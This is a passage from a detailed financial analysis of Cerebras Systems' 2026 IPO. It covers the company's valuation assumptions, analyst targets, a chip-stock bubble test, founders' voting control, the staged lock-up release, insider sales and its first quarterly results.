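| $311.07 | $46.9 billion | $28.1 billion | $20.1 billion |
| $350.00 | $52.7 billion | $31.6 billion | $22.6 billion |

Revenue of $16.7 billion is 33 times what Cerebras had in 2025. To reach that, the company would have to double its revenue every year for five years. Nvidia had about the same revenue in its 2021 financial year, almost three decades after it was founded.

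OpenAI alone could supply much of this. At the contract's price, the committed 750 megawatts would bring in $5 billion to $6.7 billion a year once they are all running, and 2 gigawatts would bring in $13 billion to $18 billion. To justify the offer price, OpenAI would therefore need to take roughly the full 2 gigawatts, or other customers would need to buy as much. The timing is tight, because OpenAI's option allows delivery as late as the end of 2030, and its payments for the earliest machines could have stopped by then.

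If OpenAI took only the committed capacity, it would receive fewer shares, which would lower the required revenue from $16.7 billion to $15.9 billion. Cerebras would then need around $10 billion a year from other customers. The valuation depends far more on whether Cerebras sells the extra capacity than on how the warrant is counted.

The profit margin is just as uncertain. A net margin of 25% requires an operating margin of about 32% before tax. Cerebras's gross margin was 45% in early 2026, but the company had warned that it would fall. SemiAnalysis's estimate of $450,000 in parts for each CS-3 implies a cost of up to $17 million per megawatt, while OpenAI pays $27 million per megawatt over the whole term. That leaves less than 40% of the payment for research, staff, tax and any data-centre costs OpenAI doesn't reimburse. The CS-4 may be cheaper to build for the same output, and other customers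 may pay more, but a 25% net margin looks optimistic for a business that mainly rents out machines to one very large buyer.

The cost of those parts also casts doubt on the assumption that Cerebras won't need to sell more shares. Machines for 2 gigawatts could cost more than $30 billion, about five times what Cerebras raised in the offering. It could borrow, or use customers' deposits and income from earlier machines, but new debt or shares would increase the revenue it needs.

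The required return has less effect. At the offer price, an investor who wanted 8% a year would need Cerebras to reach $14.1 billion of revenue, and one who wanted 15% would need $18.9 billion. On any of these assumptions, buying at $185 was a bet that Cerebras would become one of the larger suppliers of AI computing. The price was aggressive, though Cerebras had a signed contract that could be the first step toward the revenue needed to justify it. Investors who bought on the first day, at $311.07 to $350, needed Cerebras to find substantial business beyond the full OpenAI order.

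### What the analysts argued

Under US rules, underwriters may publish research on a company 25 days after it lists. That day was 8 June, and at least nine brokerages began covering Cerebras, as Cherian (2026), in *Cerebras shares climb as Wall Street brokerages back AI chip strategy*, reported. All recommended buying the shares. The targets below are the prices they expected within about a year, mostly from Stock Analysis' *Cerebras Systems Analyst Ratings* (2026):

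| Firm | Analyst | Date | Target | Diluted value at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | Atif Malik | 8 June | $340 | $104 billion |
| Craig-Hallum | | 9 June | $325 | $99 billion |
| Needham | Quinn Bolton | 8 June | $300 | $92 billion |
| Rosenblatt | Kevin Cassidy | 8 June | $300 | $92 billion |
| UBS | | 8 June | $300 | $92 billion |
| Wedbush | Bryson | 8 June | $270 | $82 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | Joseph Moore | 8 June | $250 | $76 billion |

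Moore called Cerebras "one of the most differentiated AI infrastructure companies", according to the Miami Herald's *Morgan Stanley sets first-ever Cerebras stock price target*. He argued that reasoning models would increase demand for fast answers and that Cerebras had reached this market before Nvidia. Morgan Stanley expected existing contracts to support about $6 billion of revenue by 2028. If revenue reached that figure, it would then have to grow by about two-thirds a year in 2029 and 2030 to justify the offer price, assuming a 25% margin.

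Citi's forecast was much bolder. It estimated the market for fast inference at $130 billion and expected Cerebras to win 40% to 50% of it, or $52 billion to $65 billion in revenue. Yet its $340 price target valued the company at no more than two years of that revenue, so Citi must have thought the market was many years away, the profits would be thin, or the forecast might well be wrong.

Bryson reached his $270 target by multiplying his estimate of 2028 earnings by 40 and adjusting for net cash, according to Parameter. That implies earnings of at most $6.75 a share, or about $2.1 billion on 305 million shares. If revenue matched Morgan Stanley's forecast, the net margin would be up to 34%, which is hard to reconcile with Cerebras's warning about margins. Bryson may have expected higher revenue than Morgan Stanley did.

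According to Young and the Invested (2026), he considered the OpenAI and Amazon contracts the best proof of the technology's worth because both companies know a great deal about AI hardware. The point is fair, but the warrants that both customers received weaken it.

Four of the brokerages, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Barclays and UBS, had led the sale of the shares and could hope for more business from Cerebras. The highest and lowest targets in the table both came from this group, so the prospect of more business did not clearly inflate their targets. The firms' agreement is more telling, because none of the nine advised clients to wait, even though Cerebras was losing money and was priced at more than 100 times sales.

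Most of the doubts came from people who didn't publish price targets. On 18 June, Kansal (2026), in *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026*, noted that analysts forecast strong growth but questioned whether the wafer could stay efficient as AI models grow. The Miami Herald cited Ritter's research, which found that IPOs since 1980 trailed similar companies by an average of 3.6% a year in their first five years. For IPOs since 2010, the gap in the first year was about nine percentage points. Investors who bought Snowflake shares at the first-day closing price in 2020 were still losing money in May 2026, even though the company's revenue had grown enormously.

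Most analysts kept their opinions as the shares fell. Cassidy and Bolton repeated their $300 targets on 19 August, according to Benzinga's *Cerebras Systems Analyst Price Targets* (2026). With the shares at $180 that month, MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS) Stock Forecast & Price Target* (2026) counted 12 buy recommendations, one hold and one sell. The analysts' average target was $299.90. The forecasts run until mid-2027, but the shares would have to rise 151% from their 30 November close to reach even Morgan Stanley's $250 target.

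### What would count as a bubble

People who call a market a bubble usually mean that buyers are paying more for shares than the companies' future profits can justify, because they expect to resell at a higher price. Nobody can observe what buyers expect, so we have to test the claim using prices and profits.

A test for a bubble in chip shares could require that they fall by at least half from their peak and remain below it for five years, and that profits over those years be too low to justify the peak prices. The thresholds are arbitrary, but the test needs both the price and profit conditions. Shares can fall for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or a war, and Cherian reported that investors were worried about both in early June. Fast-growing sales don't rule out a bubble. Cisco, which made equipment for the early internet, survived the dot-com crash and grew much larger, but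 its shares took more than 25 years to return to their March 2000 peak.

### The warnings and the replies

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, gave the best-known warning. In early May he likened the rise in chip shares to the last stage of the dot-com boom, according to Korea Economic Daily's *After Calling Tesla a Bubble, Michael Burry Warns of a Semiconductor Bubble*. He had bought options that would pay off if a fund of chip shares fell by more than about 30% by January 2027.

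*Michael Burry Adds To NVDA, QQQ Puts* (Jain, 2026) reports that Burry based one of his arguments on a chart comparing the path of the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, since 2022 with its path from 1996 to 2000. The two paths looked alike, but many price charts contain similar stretches, and most of those don't end in a crash.

Burry also calculated that the ten leading AI shares had risen 784% in 12 months, compared with 622% for a similar group before the dot-com crash, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Choosing the ten biggest winners guarantees a large gain, and the comparison leaves out profit growth. His comparison of Nvidia with Cisco is more useful because it shows how the boom could end. Cisco's customers bought equipment with investors' money, and when the investors stopped funding them, the orders stopped. Some of Cerebras's customers, including the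 startups that use its cloud service and OpenAI, depend on investors in the same way.

Nick Smith, an analyst at Renaissance Capital, told Morningstar that AI "can turn on a dime", which could explain why Cerebras was "getting out while the going is good", before larger companies listed. Morningstar noted that Figma had made a similar debut less than a year earlier and had since lost more than 80% of its value.

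On the day of the listing, Feldman rejected the idea that demand was speculative, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had far more demand than computing capacity (Nolan and Goldman, 2026, *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is 'not speculative'*). Such demand distinguishes 2026 from the late 1990s, when telecoms companies laid cable for traffic that took years to appear. But the shares could be overpriced even if the demand was real. Demand may also depend on AI companies charging less for their services than it costs to provide them.

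Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, replied that the AI boom was only in "the third inning", or about a third of the way through. He cited a 20% acceleration in demand over one quarter, a figure he had gathered on visits to Asia, and thought the Nasdaq index could reach 30,000 within six to nine months. Fortune (2025) reported that Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, had answered Burry's earlier bets against Palantir and Nvidia by calling the two companies "the ones making all the money". That was a good defence of Nvidia but would not have helped Cerebras, which was losing money on its operations.

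### How the warnings had fared by December

Chip shares first rose much further. In early May the semiconductor index had gained about 65% since the start of the year, which put it near 11,700. It climbed another 25% before it turned:

| Date in 2026 | Index at close | Below the record |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 14,635 | record |
| 30 September | 12,629 | 14% |
| 30 October | 10,689 | 27% |
| 20 November | 8,409 | 43% |
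| 4 December | 9,362 | 36% |

The index fell 20.6% in July, 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November. October and November were the first consecutive months since 2008 with falls of more than 10%, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026). On 4 December the index was still up 32% for the year.

Burry was therefore right about the direction, but anyone who followed him in early May first faced a steep rise. A 30% fall from its early-May level would have taken the index to roughly 8,200, and it had not closed that low by early December. The comparison is approximate because his options were on a fund that follows a slightly different index. He timed a second round of bets better, announcing them on 30 June, eight days after the record, according to Motley Fool's *"Big Short" Investor Michael Burry Is Now Betting Against Micron, Nvidia* (2026).

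Ives's forecast had until February 2027 to come true. On 4 December, even the Nasdaq-100, which covers only the exchange's largest companies and is higher than the main Nasdaq index, was at 26,887.

Part of the autumn's turmoil came from events at Nvidia rather than from demand for AI. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive around 12 November, according to headlines in *美股半导体板块盘中普遍下跌，费城半导体指数跌4.29%* (2026), from the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later, and its shares jumped 31% in a day. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) describes how the whole chip index rose by about 14%, then lost most of the gain the next day. Nvidia still ended November 25% lower. In early December it announced that it would file its quarterly report late, which gave investors another reason to sell, unrelated to whether AI shares were in a bubble.

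Chipmakers' sales showed no sign of a collapse. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year, and the company expected about $130 billion the next quarter, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). This supports Feldman's claim about demand, but it is weaker evidence against a bubble than it seems. Cisco's sales were still growing by more than half in late 2000, months after its shares peaked, because customers were spending money they had raised earlier.

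The revenue of the companies that buy the computing should give earlier warning. On 4 December the chip index fell 6.4% after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). That was roughly the same as two months before and almost 20% below OpenAI's internal target. A shortage of computing could have held revenue back, which would fit Feldman's account. But a customer that misses its target by that much is less likely to take up an option on another 1.25 gigawatts, and the offer price roughly reflected the assumption that OpenAI would.

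By the test above, a bubble in chip shares was unproven in December 2026. The index had not fallen by half, less than six months had passed since its peak, and profits were still rising. Cerebras had already met the first condition, as its shares fell 68% between their first close and 30 November, far more than the index did.

The lower price also made the company's valuation much easier to justify. At the 30 November closing price of $99.56, the same assumptions and a 25% margin require about $8.5 billion of revenue in 2030, half of what the offer price required. Cerebras could get most of that from OpenAI's committed order if the payments continued through 2030. The stock was still not cheap for its industry. Multiples.vc's *Cerebras Systems Valuation Multiples* (2026) put the company at 34.5 times revenue in November, a higher multiple than investors had paid for Nvidia in May.

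## Founders' stakes, voting control and the release of insiders' shares

Each share sold in the offering has the same claim on Cerebras's profits as one of Andrew Feldman's shares but one-twentieth of the votes. The founders and early investors therefore kept control after the IPO. Restrictions on selling most of their shares ended in stages between May and November 2026.

### What the largest holders owned

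After the offering, Feldman held 10,144,876 shares, or 4.6% of the company, according to Cerebras. About 7.65 million of these already existed, including 100,000 in two family trusts. The other 2.49 million were options that he could exercise for less than $8 each. His co-founder Sean Lie, the chief technology officer, held about half as much. Five investment firms each held more than 5% of the company:

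| Holder | Shares | Votes | Value at $185 (offer price) | Value at $311.07 (first close) | Value at $99.56 (30 November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 20.4 million | 10.9% | $3.78 billion | $6.36 billion | $2.04 billion |
| Benchmark | 17.6 million | 9.4% | $3.26 billion | $5.48 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Foundation Capital | 15.3 million | 8.2% | $2.83 billion | $4.76 billion | $1.52 billion |
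| Eclipse | 13.5 million | 7.2% | $2.49 billion | $4.19 billion | $1.34 billion |
| Alpha Wave | 12.1 million | 6.5% | $2.23 billion | $3.76 billion | $1.20 billion |
| Andrew Feldman | 10.1 million | 5.4% | $1.88 billion | $3.16 billion | $1.01 billion |
| Sean Lie | 5.3 million | 2.8% | $0.99 billion | $1.66 billion | $0.53 billion |

The last column does not account for any sales since the listing. When the shares jumped to about $125 on 1 December, Feldman's original holding would have been worth $1.27 billion.

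The founders Jean-Philippe Fricker and Michael James don't appear on the company's list of large holders. Neither is a director or executive officer, so each could own almost 5% without being listed. Gary Lauterbach isn't on the list either.

Benchmark, Foundation Capital and Eclipse are venture capital firms, and each has a partner on the six-member board. Two-thirds of Alpha Wave's shares belong to a fund whose general partner is a joint venture with Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. G42's shares carry no votes, but this fund had about 4% of the votes after the offering. That is too little to control the company, but it gives an Abu Dhabi firm a say in shareholder votes, which the settlement over G42's stake did not.

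Bloomberg's *Cerebras CEO Is Worth $3.2 Billion After Year's Largest IPO* (2026) valued Feldman's stake at the first day's closing price, but he could not have sold it for that much. The lock-up barred him from selling that day. His holding also equaled almost 30% of the 34.5 million shares sold to the public, so selling it all would have pushed the price down sharply.

Securities law limits how much Feldman can sell even after the lock-up. In any three months, an executive relying on the usual resale rule can sell no more than the greater of 1% of the publicly traded class of shares and its average weekly trading volume. Feldman's sale in August raised $47.3 million before tax, equal to 1.5% of his stake's paper value at the close of the first day of trading.

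### Feldman's remarks and his record

Feldman himself made some of the strongest claims for Cerebras, including that it had taken OpenAI's fast-inference business from Nvidia and that demand for AI chips was not speculative. He had good reason to make the case strongly, because each $10 rise in the share price was worth about $101 million to him.

Andrew Feldman is chief executive, president and chairman of the board. Cerebras had to disclose two legal cases from his time as a vice president of Riverstone Networks, a maker of networking equipment. In the first, the SEC alleged that he had helped Riverstone break securities laws and had negotiated, approved or at least known about sales in 2001 and 2002 that Riverstone accounted for improperly. He settled in 2008 without admitting or denying the allegations, agreeing to pay $289,507 plus interest and accepting a permanent injunction against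 violating federal securities laws.

The second case was criminal and based on the same alleged facts. Feldman pleaded guilty in December 2007 to one count of circumventing a company's accounting controls. The court gave him three years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

The disputed sales took place more than 20 years before the listing, but the cases are relevant to how far an investor should trust Cerebras's accounts, because the company had reported material weaknesses in its own controls. One safeguard is the audit committee, made up of three independent directors. Its chairman, Paul Auvil, was previously finance chief of the software companies VMware and Proofpoint.

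### Who controls the votes

Cerebras has three classes of common stock. The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Shares from before the offering became Class B, with 20 votes each. Class N shares, which G42 received and OpenAI and Amazon can obtain through their warrants, have none. The Class B holders' share of the votes after the base offering was:

(185.1 million × 20) ÷ (185.1 million × 20 + 30 million × 1) = 99.2%

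Class B would still have had about 86% of the votes with one vote per share. Its extra votes gave the executives, directors and 5% holders a combined 50.8%, compared with about 44% if every share had counted equally. However, they had no agreement to vote together after the IPO, and no single holder came close to a majority.

Class B holders who keep their shares gain voting power as others sell, because a Class B share normally becomes Class A when its owner sells it. If early holders sold 150 million of their 185 million Class B shares, the remaining Class B holders would own 16% of the company and have 80% of the votes. Feldman's part of the vote would rise from 4% to 17% if he kept his 7.65 million shares. Class B holders keep a majority of the votes until they own less than about 5% of the voting shares.

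The Class B share structure has no fixed end date. A founder's Class B shares convert six months after he is no longer an employee or a director, or when he dies or becomes incapacitated. All remaining Class B shares convert six months after the last founder has left. Cerebras counts Feldman, Lie, Fricker and James as founders for this purpose, but not Lauterbach. Any one of the four could therefore keep the structure in place for decades by staying on the board.

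Other rules protect the board. Shareholders elect only two of the six directors each year, so an outsider would need two annual meetings to win a majority. Shareholders can remove a director early only for cause, and only the board can fill an empty seat. Shareholders can't call a special meeting, but Feldman can. Changing the company's charter requires two-thirds of the votes.

Cerebras argued that its takeover protections would make a hostile bidder negotiate with the board, which could get shareholders a better price. Supporters of unequal votes also argue that founders need time to finish difficult projects. Cerebras's history is evidence for the value of patient investors more than for giving founders extra votes. It spent years and a great deal of money before it had a working product, and impatient shareholders might have stopped it, but it was a private company at the time, and its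 investors held board seats and could have objected.

The argument against unequal votes is that the people making decisions may bear less and less of the losses from their mistakes. If the chip fell behind its rivals, the public could own most of Cerebras and still be unable to replace the management or accept a takeover offer. Cerebras warned investors that the structure could lower its share price, because some stock indexes exclude or limit such companies and several large investors oppose unequal votes. Buyers did not seem deterred in May, when orders far exceeded the shares on offer. Even so, investors may not gain a say in the company as the insiders sell.

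### The founders' performance awards

In February 2026 the board granted Feldman 5.7 million performance-based stock units and Lie 3.3 million. Each unit becomes one Class B share if Cerebras reaches a target for its market value and the founder remains in his job. Each target releases a third of the award:

| Market value target | Feldman | Lie | Share price needed if all 226.5 million shares count | Share price needed if 34.5 million count |
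|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | 1.9 million | 1.1 million | $331 | $2,174 |
| $150 billion | 1.9 million | 1.1 million | $662 | $4,348 |
| $250 billion | 1.9 million | 1.1 million | $1,104 | $7,246 |

The two price columns differ because Cerebras counts only Class A shares when it measures its value for these awards. Just after the listing, there were few Class A shares beyond the 34.5 million sold to the public. As early holders sell or convert their Class B shares, the number of Class A shares grows and the share price needed for the awards falls.

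This is a poor way to measure performance because holders can raise the measured value by converting Class B shares into Class A, which they can do at any time without selling them. At a share price of $350, the measured value would be $12 billion with 34.5 million Class A shares and $79 billion with 226.5 million, although the company would be worth the same. Issuing new shares also makes the targets easier to reach. If the count reached the 305 million used in the fully diluted valuation, a price of $246 would meet the first target, even though anyone who had bought at the first close would be losing money. Cerebras adjusts the targets for shares it issues in a large acquisition, but disclosed no such adjustment for shares it sells to raise cash.

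The founders' share awards are hard to earn. Cerebras's market value has to average at least the target over 90 trading days, and the founders have until May 2035. At the 30 November close, all the shares together were worth about $22.6 billion, less than a third of the first target. Counting every share, that target equals a price of $331, at which Feldman's first third would be worth about $629 million. The full awards, at $1,104 a share, would be worth $6.3 billion to him and $3.6 billion to Lie. They would also give the founders 180 million votes, five times as many as all the shares sold in the offering carry.

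The board also granted Feldman 743,902 ordinary stock units and Lie 495,426, which they receive over four or five years whatever happens to the share price. At the offer price, these were worth $138 million and $92 million. The board intended most of these units to bring the founders' holdings into line with the top 10% of comparable executives. Feldman's stake already gave him a strong reason to want a higher share price, so the main argument for the extra awards is that they help keep him in the job.

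### How the lock-up opened

Instead of releasing all the insiders' shares on one day, Cerebras and its banks released them in 11 steps. The figures below, in millions of shares, are upper limits, because holders could choose not to sell:

| Earliest date for sale | Newly free | Total free |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold in the offering | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| 14 May | 2.5 | 37.0 |
| 15 May | 2.5 | 39.5 |
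| Second trading day after first-quarter results | 27.7 | 67.2 |
| Second trading day after second-quarter results | 36.4 | 103.6 |
| 19 August | 14.6 | 118.2 |
| 2 September | 14.6 | 132.8 |
| 16 September | 14.6 | 147.4 |
| 30 September | 19.4 | 166.8 |
| 14 October | 19.4 | 186.2 |
| 28 October | 19.4 | 205.6 |
| Second trading day after third-quarter results, or 9 November if earlier | about 47 | about 252 |

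The final total exceeds the number of shares outstanding because it includes options and stock awards that employees could turn into shares by November.

Only employees below the executive level could sell in the first two steps, which gave them a chance to sell near the peak while executives and venture funds had to wait. The second step also required the shares to close above $246.05, 133% of the offer price, on their first day of trading, and they closed well above that. The shares released in the two steps were worth about $1.6 billion at the first day's closing price.

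Under a single 180-day lock-up, about 218 million shares would have become available on 9 November, more than six times the number sold in the offering. A release of that size can depress the price because buyers expect many holders to sell at once. The staggered release freed at most about 47 million shares at a time. It also let more holders sell early, which should have made the price better reflect what investors as a whole thought the company was worth.

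The disadvantage was that buyers could expect more shares to come onto the market for six months. From mid-August to the end of October, another batch became available every two weeks. With more shares coming, an investor who liked the company had little reason to hurry.

The lock-up let employees sell shares to pay the tax on stock awards, and the three lead banks could release anyone from it early. Holders of about 29% of the shares and other securities were bound by separate agreements with Cerebras instead of the banks' standard lock-up. Some of these agreements didn't specifically prohibit hedging, which lets a holder protect against a falling price without selling. Company policy barred staff and directors, but not outside investors, from hedging.

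### What insiders sold

Lie sold 726,540 shares on 20 and 21 August for about $151 million, and Feldman sold 237,559 on 21 August for $47.3 million, according to two separate Cerebras filings, both titled *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026). Lie sold about 14% of his stake as disclosed before the offering, and Feldman sold about 2% of his. Lie also gave 213,074 shares to charitable funds, and Feldman gave 50,000.

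Almost all the shares they sold came from options they had just exercised. Feldman paid about $1.5 million for the shares he sold that day. The filing lists 13.9 million Class B shares that he still holds directly, more than his entire stake in May. That figure probably includes stock awards he has yet to earn, so it isn't evidence that he had been buying shares.

Both founders sold under plans they had adopted on 20 May, six days after trading began. Such a plan sets the terms of future sales in advance, which gives executives a defence against later accusations of insider trading. Executives must wait at least 90 days before the first sale, in this case until 18 August. Feldman and Lie had therefore decided within a week of the listing to sell some of their shares, and the sales reveal little about what they thought of the business in August.

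Johansen (2026), in *Insider Selling*, reported that Dhiraj Mallick, the chief operating officer, sold 396,000 shares on 29 September at an average of $204.04, for $80.8 million. That was half the shares he held, excluding options. A separate article, also titled *Insider Selling*, reported that Feldman had sold another $5.9 million of shares and that Eric Vishria, the Benchmark partner on the board, had sold 68,268 shares for about $15.7 million under a pre-arranged plan.

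Sales by directors and executives show only part of what the venture firms do with their holdings, because venture funds often distribute shares to their own investors instead of selling them. According to Feldman's filing, for example, his family trust received 120 Cerebras shares in a distribution on 24 August, presumably from a fund in which it had invested.

Four insiders sold another $9.0 million of shares around 18 November, according to Earnings Feed's *CBRS*. Some of these sales may have been to pay tax on stock awards, which employees receive every quarter and had received on 18 August. The shares closed at $82.67 on 20 November, less than half the price Feldman and Lie had received in August.

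Employees who kept their shares lost out along with the public. The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* made this point in November for the staff of Anthropic, which was preparing its own IPO. Under the lock-up's terms, Cerebras's employees could have sold up to 78.5% of their eligible shares by 28 October, including 15% in the first two days. A single release after six months, in November, would have made them wait until the shares were worth much less than the offer price.

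Selling in steps would have kept insiders from having all their savings depend on one price, though nobody could have known in May that the earliest sales would get the best prices. Anthropic was considering letting existing shareholders sell some stock in its IPO, after which they might face a longer lock-up than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Cerebras's insiders could not sell at the offer price because every share in its IPO was new.

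## The first quarterly reports and the fall below the offer price

Cerebras published its first three quarterly reports as a listed company on 23 June, 12 August and 12 November 2026. In August and November it beat its own forecasts and raised its revenue forecast for the year. The shares fell anyway, and on 30 November they closed 46% below the offer price.

The table gives the main results in millions of dollars, except for the margins and the loss per share. Core revenue is the company's own measure. It adds back the amounts deducted from revenue for customers' warrants and excludes the pass-through revenue that covers data-centre costs.

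| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Hardware | 110.6 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
| Cloud and other services | 82.8 | 126.0 | 141.9 |
| Core revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |
| Gross margin | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| Core operating margin | −2% | −16% | −14% |
| Net loss per share | $0.22 | $2.98 | $0.67 |
| Forecast of core revenue for 2026 | 855–865 | 880–890 | 940–960 |

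### June: a good quarter and a poor forecast

The June report covered the months before the IPO. Cerebras had nearly doubled its revenue in a year and lost $14.0 million. Revenue beat the $181 million analysts expected, but *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report* (Wheatley, 2026) counted the loss of 22 cents a share as a miss because analysts had expected 16 cents.

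That miss meant little because Cerebras divided its loss by 62.8 million common shares, which left out the private investors' preferred shares that had not yet converted to common stock. Divided by the roughly 185 million shares that existed just before the offering, the loss was less than 8 cents a share.

The forecast for the next quarter did more damage. Cerebras expected its core gross margin to fall from 46.5% to between 36% and 38%, and its core operating loss to grow from $3.5 million to about $60 million. Cerebras (2026) had already warned of much lower margins in its prospectus. Core gross margin leaves out pass-through costs and the warrants, so neither could explain the drop. It more likely came from the start-up costs of new data centres, which reduce real profit.

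The shares fell 10% in after-hours trading, to about $202, and dropped below $185 during trading the next day.

### August: the loss Cerebras had warned of

Reported revenue in the second quarter was 7% lower than in the first. Hardware sales halved, while cloud revenue rose 52% and made up 70% of the total. The net loss was $450.5 million.

Most of that loss came from employee stock compensation triggered by the listing. Cerebras had told IPO investors to expect a charge of about $370.9 million, and it recorded $377.0 million of stock compensation in the quarter, plus about $23 million of related payroll tax. Without these items, the operating loss would have been about $77 million.

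The fall in gross margin to 14% also overstates the decline in the core business, because deductions for customers' warrants rose from $2.1 million to $44.3 million and almost wiped out the reported profit on hardware. The core gross margin was 41%, above the company's forecast. Even so, core gross profit fell from $89.1 million to $85.2 million while core revenue grew. Cerebras had warned in May that gross profit would fall in dollars as well as in percentage terms.

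Cerebras will subtract a further $1.13 billion from revenue over the coming years. This is the amount of customer warrants on its balance sheet at the end of June, up from $152 million six months earlier. The increase is roughly what would be expected if the company's market value had met the $40 billion condition in OpenAI's warrant.

SiliconANGLE reported that the shares plunged after the August results. Core revenue had beaten the forecast of $194 million by 8%, but Cerebras expected only $214 million to $216 million for the third quarter, little more than it had just reported. Insiders were also about to be able to sell up to 36.4 million more shares. The drop didn't last. Cerebras unveiled the CS-4 on 18 August, and a few days later the two founders sold shares at an average of about $206.

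### November: a miss and a beat in the same quarter

Analysts expected third-quarter revenue of $214.7 million. Cerebras narrowly missed this estimate on reported revenue of $210.8 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026), but comfortably beat it on core revenue of $230.9 million, according to Wheatley.

Cerebras deducted $36.4 million for warrants in the quarter, and adding that back to reported revenue gives $247.2 million, which is $16.3 million too much. The excess is the pass-through revenue. Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) put core hardware revenue at $86 million, which makes it possible to estimate the whole reconciliation, in millions of dollars:

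| | Hardware | Cloud and other services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | 68.9 | 141.9 | 210.8 |
| Warrant deductions added back | about 17 | about 19 | 36.4 |
| Pass-through revenue removed | 0 | about −16 | about −16.3 |
| Core revenue | 86 | about 145 | 230.9 |

The analysts were almost certainly forecasting core revenue, because their figure matches the company's own core forecast of $214 million to $216 million. Wheatley therefore made the fairer comparison.

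Core revenue is not necessarily the best measure of the business. It sensibly excludes pass-through revenue, on which Cerebras earns almost nothing, but it also adds back deductions for warrants, which are in effect a discount. Cerebras says it adds them back because the warrants use no cash and don't reflect what it charges for its products. Revenue grew by 70% on the core measure and by 55% as reported. With pass-through revenue excluded and the warrant deductions kept, it grew by about 43%.

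The comparison of losses has the same flaw. Cerebras lost 67 cents a share, while analysts expected a loss of 14 cents, but its figure included the warrants and $155.1 million of stock compensation, which their estimate evidently left out. A 20% gross margin and operating expenses of $266.2 million imply an operating loss of about $224 million. Excluding the warrants and stock compensation, the operating loss was about $32 million, or roughly 14 cents a share. Cerebras also earned interest on the billions it had raised in May, which may have turned that smaller loss into a small profit.

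Cerebras's stock compensation expense was $9.6 million in the first quarter, before the listing. In the second quarter, the company recorded a catch-up expense for several years of awards. The third-quarter expense of $155.1 million, equal to 74% of reported revenue, was mostly the continuing cost of paying staff in stock.

The shares still rose almost 18% in late trading because Cerebras forecast fourth-quarter core revenue of $310 million to $330 million, well above the $271.2 million that analysts had predicted.

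### Whether Cerebras was delivering to OpenAI

The most important promise in the prospectus was to deliver OpenAI's 750 megawatts on schedule. In its June and August announcements, Cerebras did not disclose how many megawatts were running for OpenAI or whether it owed OpenAI any credits for late or faulty service.

Cerebras is repaying OpenAI's $1.0 billion loan in computing. According to its accounts, it had repaid $21.6 million by the end of March and $86 million by the end of June, so repayments tripled from one quarter to the next. It classed $736 million of the remainder as due within a year. To repay that in computing, it would have to supply OpenAI by mid-2027 with computing worth three and a half times what its whole cloud business earned in the first half of 2026.

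Cerebras spent $417 million on property and equipment in the second quarter, more than in all of 2025, but progress on its build-out seems to have slowed over the summer. Core cloud revenue grew by 60% in the second quarter and by only about 13% in the third. Pass-through revenue, which rises as Cerebras opens sites for OpenAI, went from $4.1 million to $14.5 million in the second quarter and then to $16.3 million in the third.

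Cerebras was mainly short of buildings with enough power. At the end of June, it had $8.6 billion in cash and investments and could borrow another $850 million, so it was not yet short of money. It had also added production lines at three contract manufacturers and secured wafers from TSMC. But the 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity it had secured by November, for delivery by the end of 2027, would not cover OpenAI's order.

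This makes the fourth-quarter forecast demanding. Core revenue grew by about $19 million in the second quarter and $21 million in the third, and Cerebras would have to add $79 million to $99 million in the fourth. It could open large sites on time or sell more hardware, which it does not have to house itself. InTickers' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis* expects the results around 12 February 2027. They will be the first real test of whether Cerebras can deliver as fast as its contracts require.

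Feldman also expects revenue to triple in 2027, to about $2.85 billion. Investors could have worked out something similar in May, because Cerebras had told them that 15% of its $24.6 billion backlog, or $3.7 billion, would become revenue in 2026 and 2027. The forecasts for the two years add up to $3.8 billion, so meeting them would mean that Cerebras was roughly on schedule. Revenue would then have to grow by 80% a year until 2030 to reach the $16.7 billion that would justify the offer price at a 25% profit margin.

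Growth on this scale may require more capital. Wheatley reported in November that Cerebras was evaluating its financing options, six months after raising $6.4 billion.

### The agreements with Oracle and Microsoft

Oracle, a partner since October, is building Cerebras's inference service into its cloud for launch in 2027. Cerebras announced an agreement with Microsoft on 12 November but disclosed little beyond the fact that it covers cloud inference. Feldman said the companies had signed it about a month earlier and that revenue should begin in the first quarter of 2027. The first amounts may be small, since Cerebras had indicated that revenue from the largest cloud companies would come in the middle of that year.

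Wheatley took the modest growth in backlog, from $25.4 billion to $26.1 billion, as a sign that the new cloud deals were small. That reasoning doesn't apply to the Microsoft deal, because the backlog figure is for the end of September and, according to Feldman, the companies signed in October. The next report should give a better idea of the deal's size, unless Microsoft pays only for what it uses, in which case little of the deal would appear in the backlog.

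Both agreements give Cerebras customers that don't depend on venture capital or on Abu Dhabi. They also increase the data-centre space Cerebras needs, unless Oracle and Microsoft provide the buildings, as Amazon does.

### From $350 to $83 and back to $126

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the $185 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May, opening | $350.00 | +89% |
| 14 May, close | $311.07 | +68% |
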